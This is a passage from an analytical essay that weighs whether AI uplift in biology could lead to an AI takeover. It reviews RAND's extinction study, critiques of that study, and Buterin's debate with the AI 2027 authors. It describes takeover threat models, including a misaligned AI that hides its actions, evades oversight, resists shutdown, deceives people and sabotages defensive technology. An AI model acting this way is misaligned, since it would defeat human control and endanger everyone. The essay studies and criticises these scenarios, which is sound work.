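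The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* in 2026. It describes several ways agents might reduce the expertise a person needs, including by choosing a program, operating it and interpreting the results. This, too, is about an agent that helps a person.

A test in which a model directs an automated laboratory on a harmless task would come closer to the fourth step, because machines would do the manual work instead of a volunteer. Success would show that a model could plan experiments, read the results and adjust its plans. But the researchers would still have given it the laboratory, the supplies and the goal. An AI that had to get these for itself, without permission, would face a different and probably harder problem.

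AI agents have acted without permission outside biology. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) compares recent cases to the rogue AI that some people fear. The 2026 cases took place in computer systems, so they are evidence about how agents behave, not about whether they could make a pathogen.

Axios also says that before AI could threaten human control, it would need to get much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These are not biological skills, and uplift trials don't test them.

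### How much harm would end human control

The fifth step is easy to get wrong because people use "catastrophe" for very different outcomes. An outbreak could kill millions of people and leave every government in place. A civilisation-wide disaster could destroy governments, trade and power supplies over much of the world and still leave the survivors in charge of what remained. Human control could also end with few deaths, if AI systems ran the economy and the armed forces and people couldn't take back control. So a higher death toll doesn't necessarily bring an AI closer to power.

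Extinction is the most extreme outcome. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that anything that could cause it has been either very unlikely or unprecedented, so past disasters offer little help in estimating its probability.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examined only human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They studied whether an AI could cause extinction and left aside whether it would try.

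Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. Getting below 4,000 survivors in a world of about eight billion people would mean killing more than 99.99995%. His team still judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat, because a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost completely lethal and an AI might spread them worldwide. The main obstacle was that the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves.

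That sounds more alarming than the report's own conclusion. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers couldn't determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility". Both versions describe a possibility without giving its probability.

Vermeer's team thought an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

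- the goal of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last of these makes a pathogen a strange weapon for an AI that still depends on people. Someone has to run the power stations and replace broken parts, so an AI that killed its maintainers too early would soon shut down. Both stories include a solution to this problem. The AI in *AI 2027* has robots, and Clymer's AI protects human followers who work for it. Whether either solution would work depends on industry rather than biology.

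RAND's researchers concluded that none of their scenarios would plausibly lead to extinction unless a person or an AI was trying to cause it. Extinction by this route therefore also depends on an AI's goals, which uplift studies don't measure.

The Existential Risk Observatory approves of RAND's choice to study abilities instead of goals. It argues that an AI capable of taking control is dangerous whatever its goals, because it might be misaligned or a malicious person might direct it. That is a good reason to take precautions before anyone knows what an AI's goals are. But the argument from uplift studies still has a gap, because someone has to show that an AI has those abilities.

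The Observatory's main objection is that RAND's threshold is too high, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing extinction.

The Observatory is right that an AI could end human control without killing nearly everyone, and RAND's report doesn't rule that out. But the bombing of Rotterdam is a weaker example than it looks. It worked as a threat because the German army had already invaded and could occupy the country, whereas a pathogen can't police a city or run a ministry. The Dutch also regained control five years later with the help of foreign armies, while the loss of control at issue here would be extremely difficult or impossible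 to reverse. An AI would need something to do the job of an occupying army, and a pathogen would at most help it reach that point.

The Observatory also objects that the researchers considered only three methods and that they overlooked hiring people instead of waiting for capable robots. The second objection seems unfair because, according to The Sociable, the report allowed for either human help or robots and listed the ability to persuade or deceive people as a requirement. A reader who commented on the Observatory's reply argued that a critic should at least be able to name a strategy the researchers had missed, since even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools.

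### What the mirror-life warning claimed

Both stories include mirror life, which might seem to fill the gap between a bad epidemic and the end of civilisation. In their 2024 warning, the scientists estimated that it would be at least a decade before people might be able to make such an organism, but they didn't predict that anyone would. Clymer's much earlier date comes from his own assumptions about AI.

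Uplift trials are of little use for assessing the risk from mirror bacteria, because they test whether people can follow known procedures, and there is no known procedure for making these bacteria. Making them would require original research, and the evidence that models help with inventing new biological threats is weaker than the evidence that they help with known ones. Even a disaster as bad as the scientists' worst fears would not by itself put an AI in charge.

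### Whether defences would improve too

In *AI 2027*, almost everyone dies within hours. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the story makes killing them much too easy. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he accepts the story's fast progress for the sake of argument, although he expects slower progress. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. The story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that a world with such medicine would also be much harder to infect.

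He starts with technology that people are already developing. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could reduce the spread of airborne disease, which he guesses would cut transmission to a quarter. Instant testing could tell infected people to stay at home and cut it to a third of what remained. Strengthening people's immune systems could divide it by another 1.5. Together these measures would divide transmission by

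4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Sensors that detect unknown viruses in the environment would also make it hard for a disease to spread around the world unnoticed, as the one in the story does.

A disease's basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person. Buterin estimates a total reduction of perhaps 10- to 20-fold, which he says would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Estimates of *R*₀ for measles usually run from 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to between 0.67 and 1, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would still spread. His claim therefore holds only near the upper end of his range.

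It also requires almost everyone to use the defences. If they reach only a share *c* of the situations in which people infect each other, the number of new infections per case is roughly

*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *c* + *c*/18)

The defences would need to cover about 71% of transmission to bring *R* below 1 for a disease with an *R*₀ of 3, and about 99% for one with an *R*₀ of 15. The model is crude, but it shows that installing the equipment everywhere could be harder than inventing it. Buterin agrees that many of his proposals would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

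He writes that a biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous for humanity. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that is already powerful and has a lot to lose. He concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life or tiny killer drones, though he thinks neither would give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

Buterin also says his defences will work only if the AI doesn't control all the local authorities that protect people, can't hack everyone's defences at once, and doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks people could meet these conditions, partly by giving everyone AI systems that are loyal to their users.

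Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), lead author of *AI 2027*, replied in the discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong. He points out that in the race ending, nobody works out how to make AI systems loyal to anyone. The first superintelligent systems are misaligned and use their lead to keep rivals from appearing. Then the only systems able to build Buterin's defences are the ones he wants to defend against, and they would sabotage any project that threatened their plans.

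Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in the same discussion. The best AI systems in the story form a coalition, so they could fail to produce a defensive technology that would hinder them, or produce a poor version. He doubts that having many more AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

This reply rebuts Buterin's argument as a criticism of the story, because the filters and sensors would help only if someone trustworthy built them, and by that point in the story nobody trustworthy can. But it shows how much the ending depends on events before the attack. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, if it prepared carefully and quickly enough. He expects that no such rival will exist, or that it will be too far behind.

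Others in the discussion questioned whether sabotage would be so easy to hide. Tom Davidson suggested that a company's employees could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had left out a great idea, that would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo thought the employees wouldn't be able to agree on what such an omission meant, just as the public can't agree on whether OpenAI's failure to adopt stricter governance is suspicious. Lukas Finnveden replied that the employees would have more influence over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences.

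They also disagreed about how large a lead an AI would need. Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. Davidson thinks six months might not matter much if building physical infrastructure and taking over both take years. The size of the lead needed affects how the scenario ends more than any detail of the pathogen does, and uplift trials can't determine it.

Kokotajlo also suspects that real events would be much messier than the story, perhaps more like a war than a single biological strike. He and his co-authors kept the ending simple partly to save words. He still thinks humanity's position would be grim if its companies and governments trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

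Defences look more promising against people who misuse AI than against an AI attempting a takeover, because those people don't control the companies and public health agencies that would build them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises a RAND report that sets out nine ways to reduce the risk of misuse. It calls AI-enabled bioweapons potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health services and AI companies develop suitable safeguards. A filter or sensor that works against a terrorist could fail against an AI that had designed it, so the prospects for stopping misuse don't show whether a takeover could be stopped.

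### Some other way to win

Someone who believes the takeover stories can accept every objection so far and still think an AI could take over. The writers never claimed that the AI would have to use this pathogen or hire those workers, and chose one route only because a story needs one. Demski writes that if a misaligned superintelligence arises, the method it chooses will probably be better than any plan people can come up with. On this view, showing that one route is difficult does little to show that a takeover is unlikely, and uplift studies are irrelevant to the question.

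The argument has some force, because a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without predicting any of the grandmaster's moves. Pointing out a flaw in one line of attack wouldn't change the likely result, because the grandmaster would see the flaw too and choose a different attack.

But it assumes that people will build a superintelligence, an AI so much more capable than humanity that it would find a way past any obstacle. The biology in the stories is only an illustration if that assumption is true. Otherwise, someone has to show how the AI would overcome the particular obstacles. One reader in the LessWrong discussion suspected that arguments about methods are usually a substitute for an argument about how much smarter than people an AI would be.

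Uplift studies can neither support nor refute that premise. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A trial could easily find that novices do no better with a chatbot from 2025, and that result is just as likely whether people build a superintelligence ten years later or never do. A large benefit would also be weak evidence, because a chatbot can be an excellent biology tutor without being able to outwit governments. Fast improvement from one model to the next might be a sign that AI is progressing quickly in general, but there are more direct ways to measure that.

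A sceptic can't use the laboratory trial of 2026 to show that a superintelligence couldn't make a pathogen. A writer who presents uplift studies as evidence that a takeover is likely can't also say that the method of takeover doesn't matter, and has to defend each step from a person's test score to an AI in control.

The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces, whereas people currently own the power stations, the factories and the computers that an AI runs on. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player. Nobody knows how much intelligence would make up for such a disadvantage, and the answer might depend on how long the AI could wait and what it could learn without experiments. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having people hand over the factories and weapons before the AI attacks, so its ending depends less on the AI's skill with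 pathogens than on how much people have already given it.
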